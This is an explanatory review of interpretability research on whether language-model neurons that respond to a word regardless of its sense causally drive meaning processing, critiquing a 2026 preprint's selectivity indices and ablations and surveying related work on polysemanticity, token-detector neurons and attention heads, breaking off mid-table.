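# Do neurons that encode word identity drive the processing of meaning in language models? What ablation shows

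## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

The word "bank" can mean a business that lends money or the side of a river. A language model, which is a program that predicts how a text continues, receives the same input for "bank" in both cases. It should still make words like "loan" and "account" more likely when the text is about loans, and "river" and "shore" more likely when it is about rivers. Some units inside the model respond to "bank" whichever meaning the writer intended. Researchers use ablation to test whether these units help the model arrive at the right meaning or only register that the word is "bank". They overwrite the activity of a chosen group of units, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure how the predictions change.

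Those four test words come from *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a preprint by Ait Hou and Hwa (April 2026) that put the question in its present form. Its hypothesis was that signals about which word is present play a "primary, causal role" in a model's processing. Understanding that hypothesis, and what would count against it, requires a rough picture of how a model gets from a word to a prediction.

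### From a token to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. "Bank" is normally a single token, while a rare word may take up several. The model stores one fixed vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary, and its first step is to look up the vector for each token in the text. "Bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside therefore start with the same vector, and any later difference between them has to come from the surrounding words.

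Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) examines the limiting case of a transformer with no layers. This model turns the current token's vector directly into a prediction of the next token, so at best it can match how often each token follows the current one in ordinary text. After "bank", it would predict the same mix of banking words and river words regardless of the earlier text.

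Real models put a stack of layers between the lookup and the prediction. GPT-2, the small OpenAI model from 2019 that supplied Ait Hou and Hwa's primary results, has 12 of them; LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they examined, has 80. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its feed-forward block, or MLP:

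$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the sum of what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_\ell$ is what its MLP adds. At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus every addition since, and all later layers can read from it. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later component deletes it by adding its negative, and they report hints that some neurons and heads do this. Without such a deletion, the fact that the token was "bank" remains available deep in the network even if no neuron repeats it.

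Only attention heads move information between positions, since the MLP processes each position separately. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to each position it can access, takes a weighted mix of the contents of their residual streams, and adds the result to the stream at the given position. In "the river burst its bank", a head at "bank" can bring in information from "river". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components can pass information to one another, across layers or positions, only through the residual stream.

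In GPT-type models, heads can use only the current position and earlier ones. In the phrase "the bank of the river", nothing the model computes at "bank" can depend on "river", because "river" comes later. If the model determines the sense of "bank" at all, it does so at a later position, where heads can use both words. BERT and ELECTRA, two older models that Ait Hou and Hwa also examined, use context from both sides.

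That leaves the MLP, which is where the neurons are. In this literature a "neuron" is one unit in the MLP's hidden layer, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe it as a pair of vectors. The first, the key $k_i$, is a template for detecting a pattern. The model takes the dot product of the key with the incoming stream $x$ and passes the result through a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation. The second vector, the value $v_i$, is what the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by the activation:

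$$m(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant. GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, and LLaMA-2 multiplies two detectors together, but each neuron still scales one fixed vector, $v_i$. A neuron with activation 0 adds nothing, and one with activation 3 adds three times $v_i$. Because $v_i$ is fixed, only the neuron's activation changes from one text to the next, and ablation overwrites this single number.

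These units are singled out because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which distinguishes individual units from arbitrary combinations of them. The residual stream has no such special axes. One could rotate it, rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model with the same behaviour. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for units that lie along special axes. It adds that such axes make a network more likely to align its neurons with recognisable properties of the input, but don't guarantee that it will.

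Geva and colleagues studied what text activates individual neurons in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and retrieved the 25 fragments of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and its top examples include both things used as substitutes in German service and, apparently, a footballer coming off the substitutes' bench. This neuron seems very much to respond to the word regardless of its sense. A neuron in layer 6 responded to "base" or "bases" in military contexts, which ties the word to one of its meanings. In higher layers, the students more often found fragments that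 shared a topic, such as television shows, but no word.

A neuron's top examples show when it is most active, but not what the model would lose without it. Two other results from the same experiments suggest that this question will seldom have a simple answer. First, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, which is hundreds at once, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single neuron in it. One neuron therefore rarely determines the layer's prediction, which is a good reason to ablate neurons in groups. Second, when Geva and colleagues converted the value vectors into predictions, those from layers 1 to 10 almost never agreed with the token that followed the neuron's top example. They suggest that early layers, where word-like patterns are most common, may use a different coding from the output.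 Whether or not that is the reason, the natural guess is that an early neuron for "bank" affects the prediction mainly through later components that use its vector.

After the last layer the model takes the stream at the final position, normalises it, and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

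$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where $h_L$ is the stream after the last layer and LN is the normalisation. The output is therefore a whole distribution and never a single word, and experimenters can compare the distributions before and after an ablation, commonly with KL divergence, a measure of how far one lies from the other.

### Polysemy and polysemanticity

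A word is polysemous if it has several senses. Linguists often reserve the term for words whose senses are related, like the "mouth" of a person and of a river, and would call "bank" a homonym. Ait Hou and Hwa use "polysemous" for both kinds. They cite an estimate that over 80% of frequent English words are polysemous, so "bank" is not unusual.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and rules out the possibility that it detects some subtle feature cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make a network's computation much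 harder to follow. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are in effect 25 connections to understand.

The best-known explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. So a network can give each feature its own direction, with some interference between features, and the interference does little harm when the features rarely occur together. In one of the toy models in Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper, five sparse features were arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. In such a scheme, each neuron helps represent many features, so it will look polysemantic.

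Polysemantic neurons are not enough to show that a model uses superposition. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it, a distinction drawn in the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the geometric reason. If perpendicular features are rotated away from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to several features even though no two features overlap. Bricken and colleagues give an even smaller counterexample, a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If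 it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Because the second arrangement has the lower loss, training makes the neuron polysemantic without any superposition.

A neuron that is active for "bank" in the sense of both a lender and a riverside looks, on the standard measures, like two unrelated concepts squeezed into one unit, but it may only be responding to the word. The difference matters to interpretability researchers because they build tools to undo superposition, above all sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that are supposed to have one meaning each. If researchers count such neurons as superposition, they overestimate the problem, and they can also mistake a feature that stands for a word for one that stands for a concept. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking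 Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, had already used words with several senses to check what these tools recover. Ait Hou and Hwa used words of this kind to study the neurons themselves.

A neuron can help encode a word's identity and also be in superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports early-layer neurons that jointly detect compounds such as "social security". Each neuron also responds to many other inputs, some more strongly than to the compound, so only the neurons' combined activity identifies the compound reliably. If single words work the same way, a neuron could help signal "bank" regardless of sense and still be in superposition with respect to many other words. Superposition would then explain its responses to those other words, but not its response to both senses of "bank".

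### Two questions about word identity

The hypothesis in the April 2026 preprint has two parts. The first, about measurement, is that much of the overlap people attribute to superposition comes from shared words. The second, about causation, is that neurons encoding word identity play a "primary, causal role" in processing meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa tested the causal part by ablating sense-blind neurons, which are active for a word but show little measured difference between its senses. This had very little effect on how the model handled the senses. In their discussion, they therefore retreat to a narrower claim, accepting that these neurons probably encode the word before the model has settled its meaning and insisting only that nobody should count them as evidence of superposition.

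The phrase "word identity drives processing" covers two questions, and whether the causal hypothesis failed depends on which one it was meant to answer.

One question is whether a language model needs information about which word it was given. It does, because the token is its input, and replacing "bank" with "violin" will change its predictions. This is clear without ablation, and no ablation result could overturn it.

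The other question is whether the model needs a *particular group of neurons* that carries this information to settle the meaning. A yes to the first question does not answer this one. Suppose, for illustration, that a neuron in layer 2 responds to "bank" in every context and adds its vector to the stream, and that a neuron in layer 6 responds when the stream contains both "bank" and something to do with money, and makes "loan" more likely. If the layer-6 neuron gets "bank" from the layer-2 neuron's vector, ablating the layer-2 neuron damages the model's handling of the lender sense. But the original token vector is still in the stream too. If the layer-6 neuron relies on that instead, the model will distinguish the lender sense from the riverside sense as well as before, even without the layer-2 neuron. The layer-2 neuron might still be useful for something else, such as helping to predict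 the grammar of what follows a noun.

In both versions the layer-2 neuron has the same activations on the same texts. Someone who only recorded when it responds would call it a "bank" neuron either way, and couldn't tell whether the meaning depends on it. Ablation can distinguish the two versions, at least in a circuit this simple. The result would apply to the neurons removed, but not necessarily to others that respond to the same word, so the experimenter's choice of neurons matters a good deal.

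## What it means for a neuron to encode word identity

A neuron "for the word bank" might respond to the spelling b-a-n-k, to the noun in singular and plural, to lending institutions under any name, or to one institution such as the Bank of England. Its activations would be the same in each case on most texts about banks, so an experimenter has to find texts where they would differ.

### Form, word, sense and entity

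A word form is a spelling. A word, as dictionaries count them, can have several forms and senses. A named entity is a particular person, place or organisation, and can have several names. Each pair below matches on some of these and differs on others.

| Pair | Form | Word | Sense | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mouse" and "mice" (the animal) | different | same | same | – |
| "mouth" of a person and of a river | same | same | different | – |
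| "bank" the lender and the riverside | same | different (homonyms) | different | – |
| "sofa" and "couch" | different | different | same | – |
| "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" | different | different | – | same |
| "Paris" in France and in Texas | same | same | – | different |
| "the US president" in 1862 and in 2010 | same | same | same | different |

If a neuron responds to "Mark Twain" but not to "Samuel Clemens", it responds to the name rather than the person. Aliases can therefore test whether "entity cells", which some researchers propose as neurons for particular people or places, respond to the entity or only to one of its names. Synonyms and homonyms can similarly test whether a neuron responds to an ordinary word's meaning or only to its form.

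Ait Hou and Hwa count a homonym like "bank" as one word with two senses but separate nouns from verbs, so "brush" appears twice in their data.

Many words are split into more than one token, which is a further complication. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to identify the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream at each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of an entity such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop.

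Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or entity. Their probes were linear, so the token information could survive in a form that linear probes can't detect. Still, the result suggests that token identity and word identity are separate inside these models. It gives no reason to expect the identity of a single-token word like "bank" to fade in the same way.

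### Comparing pairs of sentences

Before sorting individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much a layer's activity as a whole depends on the word and how much on the sense. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which human annotators marked the dictionary sense of each word. For each word they chose two clearly different senses, and then they paired sentences in a 2×2 design:

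| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" the lender, twice | "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym, such as "sofa" and "couch" | two unrelated words, such as "bank" and "violin" |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the target word's last token. They then compared the activations for the two sentences in each pair, mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation patterns are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. Most conditions had about 100 pairs per word. Synonyms were harder to find in the corpus, and only 251 of the 407 words had a usable one.

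In all nine models, pairs that shared only a word had more similar activations than pairs that shared only a sense. To put a number on the difference, Ait Hou and Hwa define the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{sense}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average similarity for one of four groups of pairs, those that share only the word, only the sense, both, or neither. In LLaMA-2-70B, averaged over layers, the similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the sense, a difference of 0.041. The reported ratio of 0.45 implies that the range from "neither" to "both" was only about 0.09.

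The ratio $R_{\text{lex}}$ is easier to interpret if we assume that sharing a word adds a fixed amount $W$ to the similarity, sharing a sense adds a fixed amount $S$, and the two don't interact. The numerator is then $W - S$ and the denominator $W + S$, so the word's share of the total is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.735 at layer 0, the first layer, to 0.290 at layer 11, the last. Under this assumption, the word's share drops from about 87% to about 65%. The drop agrees with Minegishi and colleagues, whose tests of sparse autoencoders also suggested that deeper layers help to separate a word's senses.

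Most of the overlap in GPT-2's first layer seems to come from the input, and the model then reduces it. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio from GPT-2's raw token vectors, before any layer had acted on them, and got 0.713. The ratio is only 0.022 higher at layer 0, and it drops to 0.629 at layer 1, below the baseline. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude from the small increase at layer 0 that the model amplifies the word signal beyond reusing the token, but this description fits LLaMA-2-13B better, where the ratio rises from 0.815 to 0.911. In BERT and ELECTRA, the two models that use context from both sides, the ratio is already below the baseline at layer 0.

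The baseline also exposes a weakness in the ratio. A word's raw token vector is the same for both of its senses, so $M_{\text{word}}$ should equal $M_{\text{both}}$ on these vectors. The ratio is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar vectors than unrelated words do. Under the additive reading, sense would still account for about 14% of the overlap, even though the vectors carry no information about which sense the writer intended. A falling ratio can therefore mean that the model is separating the senses of one word, making synonyms more alike, or both.

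Another complication is that GPT-2 processes each target word without the text that follows it. If the clue to the word's sense comes after the word in many of the SemCor sentences, the activations at that word will look unrelated to its sense, even if the model resolves the sense a few tokens later. Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant correlation between the ratio and position (presumably the word's position in the sentence), which is mildly reassuring. A direct check would compare sentences whose clue comes before the word with sentences whose clue comes after it.

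### Sorting neurons by sense

To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use what they call the Sense Selectivity Index. For a given word and a given neuron $j$, it is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two senses, divided by the typical spread within a sense:

$$\mathrm{SSI}_j = \frac{|\mu_A^j - \mu_B^j|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^j}$$

This quantity is Cohen's $d$. If a neuron averages 1.4 on lender sentences and 1.0 on riverside sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each, its index is 2. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. Neurons with an index between 0.5 and 2 get neither label.

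These cut-offs are not absolute, and a "blind" neuron can still carry a little information about sense. If activations follow a normal distribution, an observer who sees only the activation of a neuron with an index of 2 can guess the sense correctly about 84% of the time. With an index of 0.5, the figure is about 60%, compared with 50% by chance.

The definition of a sense-blind neuron also doesn't mention any other word. Half of a layer's neurons are above the layer's median on any given sentence, so if Ait Hou and Hwa mean that median, being above it is a weak test. A neuron that is equally active for "bank", "violin" and a comma would meet the definition, even though it doesn't encode the word "bank".

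The index is also an estimate from few sentences. Each word has between 5 and 15 per sense, with a mean of 10.3. Suppose that activations are normally distributed with equal spread in both senses, that the sentences are independent, and that each sense has $n$ of them. The estimated $d$ then converts directly into the $t$ statistic of a standard significance test:

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

With $n = 5$, an index of 2 corresponds to $t \approx 3.16$ on 8 degrees of freedom. A neuron with no real preference for either sense would exceed that index by chance about 1.3% of the time. With $n = 10$, the same index gives $t \approx 4.47$ on 18 degrees of freedom, and the chance rate is about 0.03%.

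Ait Hou and Hwa report that between 0.72% and 0.88% of neurons in each layer of GPT-2 are sense-selective, or 22 to 27 neurons out of 3,072. Chance would produce more than that for a word with five sentences per sense, but only about one neuron for a word with ten. If the words were spread evenly between 5 and 15 sentences per sense, the chance rate would average about 0.2%, roughly a quarter of the observed rate. In that case, most of the neurons identified are probably truly sense-selective, but a fair number may have been included by chance, mainly for the words with the fewest sentences.

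The normality assumption is questionable, since neuron activations are often heavily skewed. One can get a baseline without assuming normality by shuffling the sense labels among a word's sentences, recomputing the index, and counting how many neurons still exceed 2. Ait Hou and Hwa don't report this baseline.

Mistakes in the other direction probably matter more for the sense-blind group. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron whose true $d$ is 0.8, conventionally a large effect, will have a measured $d$ below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. The sense-blind group can therefore include neurons that respond quite differently to the two senses, and ablating the group ablates those neurons too.

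### Finding word neurons without sense labels

If one defines a group of neurons by their indifference to sense, it is hardly a discovery that they are indifferent to sense. To avoid this circularity, Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for what they call form detectors, using only the identity of the word. For each word and neuron they multiply two quantities:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \mathrm{CV}) \times d_{\text{other words}}$$

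A neuron's score for a word is its consistency multiplied by its specificity. Consistency is one minus the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation across all sentences with the word, divided by the mean activation. Specificity is Cohen's $d$ between the neuron's activations on this word and on other words. For example, a neuron that averages 2.0 on "bank" with a standard deviation of 0.4 has a CV of 0.2 and a consistency of 0.8. If it averages 0.5 on other words and the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, its specificity is 3 and its score is 2.4. The neurons with the highest scores for a word are its form detectors.

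In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind, and only 0.1% were sense-selective. Ait Hou and Hwa take this as confirmation that the neurons that look polysemantic mainly respond to the word itself.

With ten sentences per sense, estimates scatter, so a neuron with no sense preference will come out below 0.5 about 72% of the time. The observed share of form detectors below 0.5, 67.3%, is close to that and so is compatible with nearly all of them having no sense preference. But the same 72% applies to any neuron without a sense preference, including one that has nothing to do with words. Whether form detectors are unusual depends on how many neurons in general fall below 0.5, and Ait Hou and Hwa's layer-by-layer table covers only those above 2.

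The 0.1% rate of sense-selectivity among form detectors is about one-eighth of the rate for all neurons in GPT-2. Part of this difference follows from how the score works. If a neuron's activation differs a lot between the lender and riverside senses of "bank", it also varies a lot across all "bank" sentences, which lowers its consistency. The score therefore penalises differences between senses, even though it doesn't use sense labels.

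The 67.3% is the share of form detectors that are sense-blind. The share of sense-blind neurons that are form detectors could be tiny. When Ait Hou and Hwa later correct polysemanticity scores for shared words, they use the top 50 form detectors per word, about 1.6% of a GPT-2 layer. If two-thirds of those are sense-blind, that is about 34 neurons. If 1,000 neurons in the layer were sense-blind for that word, a plausible number chosen for illustration, only 3.4% of them would be form detectors. The main ablations removed sense-blind neurons, so most of the neurons they removed may not encode word identity in any meaningful sense.

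### Reading the word and the sense from groups

Ait Hou and Hwa also trained probes on each group of neurons in GPT-2 to see which information the group carries jointly.

| Neurons given to the probe | Accuracy for sense | Accuracy for word form |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% | about 85% |
| Random | 68.9% | about 85% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% | about 85% |

The last column matters most for the causal question. The sense-blind neurons carry the word's identity, but no better than the sense-selective neurons or a random selection. Word identity is spread across the layer, so removing the sense-blind group would remove only one of many copies. Later layers could still get the word's identity from the remaining neurons or from the original token vector in the residual stream.

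The contrast in the sense column looks large, with the sense-blind group even scoring below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common senses. Accuracy can fall below 50% because Ait Hou and Hwa tested each sentence with a probe trained on all the others. With ten sentences per sense, holding out a lender sentence leaves nine lender sentences and ten riverside sentences for training, so a probe with no other information will predict the riverside sense and be wrong. The reverse happens when a riverside sentence is held out.

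A more serious problem is that the sense labels also determined which neurons went into which group. If the same sentences were used to choose the neurons and test the probes, the selection itself would create some of the gap between the groups' scores. Neurons that happened to separate the senses in those sentences would go into the sense-selective group and raise its score, while neurons that happened not to would go into the sense-blind group and lower its score.

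Another experiment in the same preprint shows a much smaller gap, of 6 percentage points rather than 49. For 20 nouns with sense-labelled sentences from Wikipedia, Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the sense from GPT-2's activations. Classifiers using the most selective quarter of neurons reached 89.8%, compared with 88.3% for all neurons and 83.6% for sense-blind neurons. The 83.6% is hard to judge without knowing how common each noun's main sense is, because always guessing that sense could also score well.

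One plausible reason is that weak signals add up. If 100 neurons each have a $d$ of 0.3, and their variations are independent, the best weighted combination of them has a $d$ of $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$. Each neuron would count as sense-blind if its $d$ were measured exactly, but together they would separate the senses very well. A probe needs many sentences to find the right weights, and ten per sense is not many. So I hesitate to conclude from the 41.9% that the sense-blind neurons as a group contain no information about sense.

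### Neurons that suppress the word they detect

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) had already defined a stricter kind of word neuron in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, which studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each of its neurons is either active or exactly zero. Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if it responds to a set of at most five tokens. Each token must activate the neuron at least 95% of the times it occurs, and the set must account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.

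The largest model Voita and colleagues studied, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles", so in the terms of the table above they detect a word across its forms. Earlier context has almost no influence on whether these neurons are active, but it could still affect how strongly they are active, and the study did not compare different senses of a word. Its criteria also use a fixed threshold, so a word can have no detector, whereas ranking neurons by the form-detector score always produces a top 50, even when no neuron is dedicated to the word.

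Voita and colleagues compared the vector each detector adds to the stream with the model's vocabulary, to see which next tokens it makes more or less likely. A detector for "school" in layer 10 promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and most strongly suppresses "school", "School" and "schools". Surprisingly, over 80% of the token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them.

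Voita and colleagues interpret this as a way of deleting the current token, since the model has to turn its representation of that token into a prediction of the next one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the same neurons more modestly, as suppressing repetitions. The comparison with the vocabulary directly supports the modest description, because it shows that the neuron makes a second "school" less likely, but it doesn't show that later layers lose the information about which word it was. A neuron's activation can encode a word perfectly while its output helps remove that word, so if the deletion account is right, ablating such a neuron would leave *more* information about word identity in the stream.

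Later research has found many neurons that suppress tokens, but these are mostly neurons identified by the tokens they affect in the output, which need not respond to any particular word in the input. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a large family of late-layer neurons that promote or suppress coherent sets of tokens, such as single-digit numbers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) sorts groups of neurons by the behaviour they are necessary and sufficient for. Of these groups, 19.5% suppress tokens, and the neurons that suppress or promote individual tokens are concentrated in the last layers.

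The OPT result also may not carry over to newer models. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models with gated MLPs, the design used in LLaMA-2, in which each neuron multiplies the outputs of two detectors. In the early-middle layers, many neurons add a direction similar to one they detect, and neurons tend to subtract it only towards the last layers. The pattern in OPT and GPT-2 is closer to the reverse, with suppression in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze caution that the comparison with OPT is inexact, because Voita and colleagues did not compare input vectors with output vectors.

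Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) report in *Closed Gates Leak* that a neuron in a gated MLP is slightly active even when its gate is closed, but with the opposite sign. A neuron that normally reinforces a direction then subtracts a little of it. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, and over a whole layer these small effects add up, so the MLP writes against whatever it reads, by 15% to 46% of its size on average. This would weaken the signal for "bank" along with everything else, even if no neuron for "bank" were involved. GPT-2 has no gates, and its damping comes from active neurons that write against their own input. In OPT-1.3B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found no damping of what the previous layer had written, so the suppression by OPT's token detectors is less likely to be just part of a general shrinkage.

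Ait Hou and Hwa classified neurons only by their activations, so their results don't show whether a GPT-2 neuron that detects a word's form strengthens or weakens that word's signal in the residual stream.

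## What counts as processing meaning

Whether neurons that encode word identity drive the processing of meaning depends on which abilities count as processing meaning. Experimenters have tested at least four such abilities.

| Ability | What the model has to do | A test with "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sense | Respond to the sense that fits the context | In a text about rowing, make "shore" more likely than "loan" |
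| Handling synonyms and translations | Match different words that share a meaning | Give the French "rive" for the riverside and "banque" for the lender |
| Recalling facts | Retrieve what it learned about the thing a word names | Complete "The Bank of England was founded in" with "1694" |
| Predicting in general | Give a high probability to whatever comes next | Predict every token of an ordinary text about banks |

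If a model reads "Anna rowed to the bank" and then makes "river" and "shore" more likely than "loan", it has chosen the right sense of "bank". The same model might still translate the word into French as "banque", a financial bank, because that pairing was far more common in its training data. It might also correctly give the year the Bank of England was founded, since it can learn the year from the whole name without distinguishing the two senses.

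A model can completely lose the ability to choose between a word's senses with little change in its general prediction score. After "bank", tokens such as "of", "and" and the full stop are likely in either sense. If they take 95% of the probability, losing the sense would only change how the model divides the other 5%. Damage to the model's ability to predict punctuation would have a large effect on general prediction without affecting its choice of sense.

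Ait Hou and Hwa use more than one of these notions. Their hypothesis is about the model's processing in general. When they compare pairs of sentences, they treat shared meaning as synonymy. Their labels for single neurons and their conclusion that sense-blind neurons matter little are both about choosing between two senses of one word. We can't infer from a result about sense choice whether the same neurons help with translation or facts.

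### When the clue comes after the word

A left-to-right model can't use a clue to a word's sense until it has read the clue. Attention heads use three vectors per token: a query and a key, which set the attention weights, and a value, which supplies the content to be moved. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) notes that in standard models these vectors stay fixed once computed, so a clue that comes after "bank" never updates the vectors at "bank".

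The sentences "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was insolvent" are identical through "bank", so every neuron has the same activation at that word in both. If all the sentences for a word were like this, every neuron would have a Sense Selectivity Index of zero, even in a model that separated the senses perfectly one or two tokens later.

Real collections of sentences mix early and late clues, which shrinks the index without bringing it to zero. Suppose a neuron would have an index of $d$ if the clue always came first, but only a share $q$ of the sentences have it there. Suppose also that in the remaining sentences the neuron's activation averages halfway between its values for the two senses. The measured index is then

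$$d_{\text{measured}} = \frac{q\,d}{\sqrt{1 + q(1-q)\,d^2/4}}$$

A strongly selective neuron with $d = 3$ would have a measured $d$ of 1.2 if half the sentences had an early clue, and would lose its "sense-selective" label. If one sentence in six had an early clue, its measured $d$ would be 0.44, and Ait Hou and Hwa would call it sense-blind if it was active enough.

This could affect a large part of their data, because 62% of their words are verbs. In English, the object that settles a verb's sense usually follows it, as in "broke the promise" and "broke the glass". Rivière and Trott (2025) dropped all verbs from their dataset for this reason in *Start Making Sense(s)*, their study of how left-to-right models choose senses. But the sentences in SemCor come from longer, natural texts, where the subject or topic may reveal the sense before the verb appears.

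BERT and ELECTRA offer a rough check, since they read the text on both sides of a word. If late clues were hiding many sense-selective neurons in GPT-2, these two models should have more of them. They have slightly fewer. Averaged over layers, Ait Hou and Hwa's figures are 0.78% of neurons in GPT-2, 0.69% in BERT and 0.67% in ELECTRA. The comparison isn't decisive, because the models also differ in other ways, especially in how they were trained. It also covers only the selective neurons, so late clues could still have moved many neurons from the unlabelled middle into the sense-blind group.

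In a left-to-right model, "sense-blind" therefore covers both neurons that have access to the word's sense but respond the same way regardless and neurons that have not yet received any information about the sense. An experimenter can separate them by using only sentences with the clue before the word, or by also recording neurons at a later position. Ablation requires the same care, because overwriting neurons at "bank" leaves untouched the neurons at later positions, which process the sense whenever the clue comes after the word.

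### How the clue reaches the word

Even with the clue in the right place, attention has to bring it to the ambiguous word. Rivière and Trott looked for the heads that do this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers also released copies saved during training. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in the word before an ambiguous noun, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Each of the 504 pairs had an average human rating of how related the two uses of the noun were, from 1 (totally unrelated) to 5 (same sense).

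They measured the distance between a model's two vectors for "lamb", and then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that these distances explained. It would be 1 if the distances predicted the ratings perfectly. The smallest model, Pythia-14M, has 14 million parameters and reached 0.15. Pythia-410M reached 0.524, and the best model in the family, with 6.9 billion parameters, reached 0.598. Agreement between human raters corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.64.

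Two of Pythia-14M's 24 attention heads, both in layer 3, stood out. One, which Rivière and Trott label (3,2), gave the clue 0.76 of its attention on average, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. For both heads, attention to the clue rose during training at about the same time as $R^2$. Most of the improvement in $R^2$ came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, it was close to its final value. Rivière and Trott found similar timing in nine more copies of the model, each trained from a different random start. However, the head that attended most to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the others.

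A head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" could simply be attending to the previous word, because the clue always came just before the noun. Rivière and Trott tested this by inserting words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head (3,2) now attended mainly to "of", so it relies largely on position. Head (3,1) still attended to "friendly", but neither head generalized well to sentences in which a verb or another noun gave the clue. Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clue in all of these cases.

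A head like (3,2) can deliver the clue by looking one token back, whatever the current word is. At least part of choosing a sense can therefore happen without neurons that identify the word, although a later part of the model still has to combine "lamb" with "marinated".

Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads they had selected. They set each head's query and key weights to zero, so that it could no longer pick out tokens by their content but still passed information along. In a second version, they reset these weights to their values from the first training step. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers. The table shows how much more damage disabling the selected heads caused than disabling the comparison heads, estimated across the training checkpoints.

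| | Pythia-14M (layer 3) | Pythia-410M (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 24 | 384 |
| Heads chosen for ablation | 2 | 6 |
| Extra loss of $R^2$, weights set to zero | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Extra loss of $R^2$, weights from step 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
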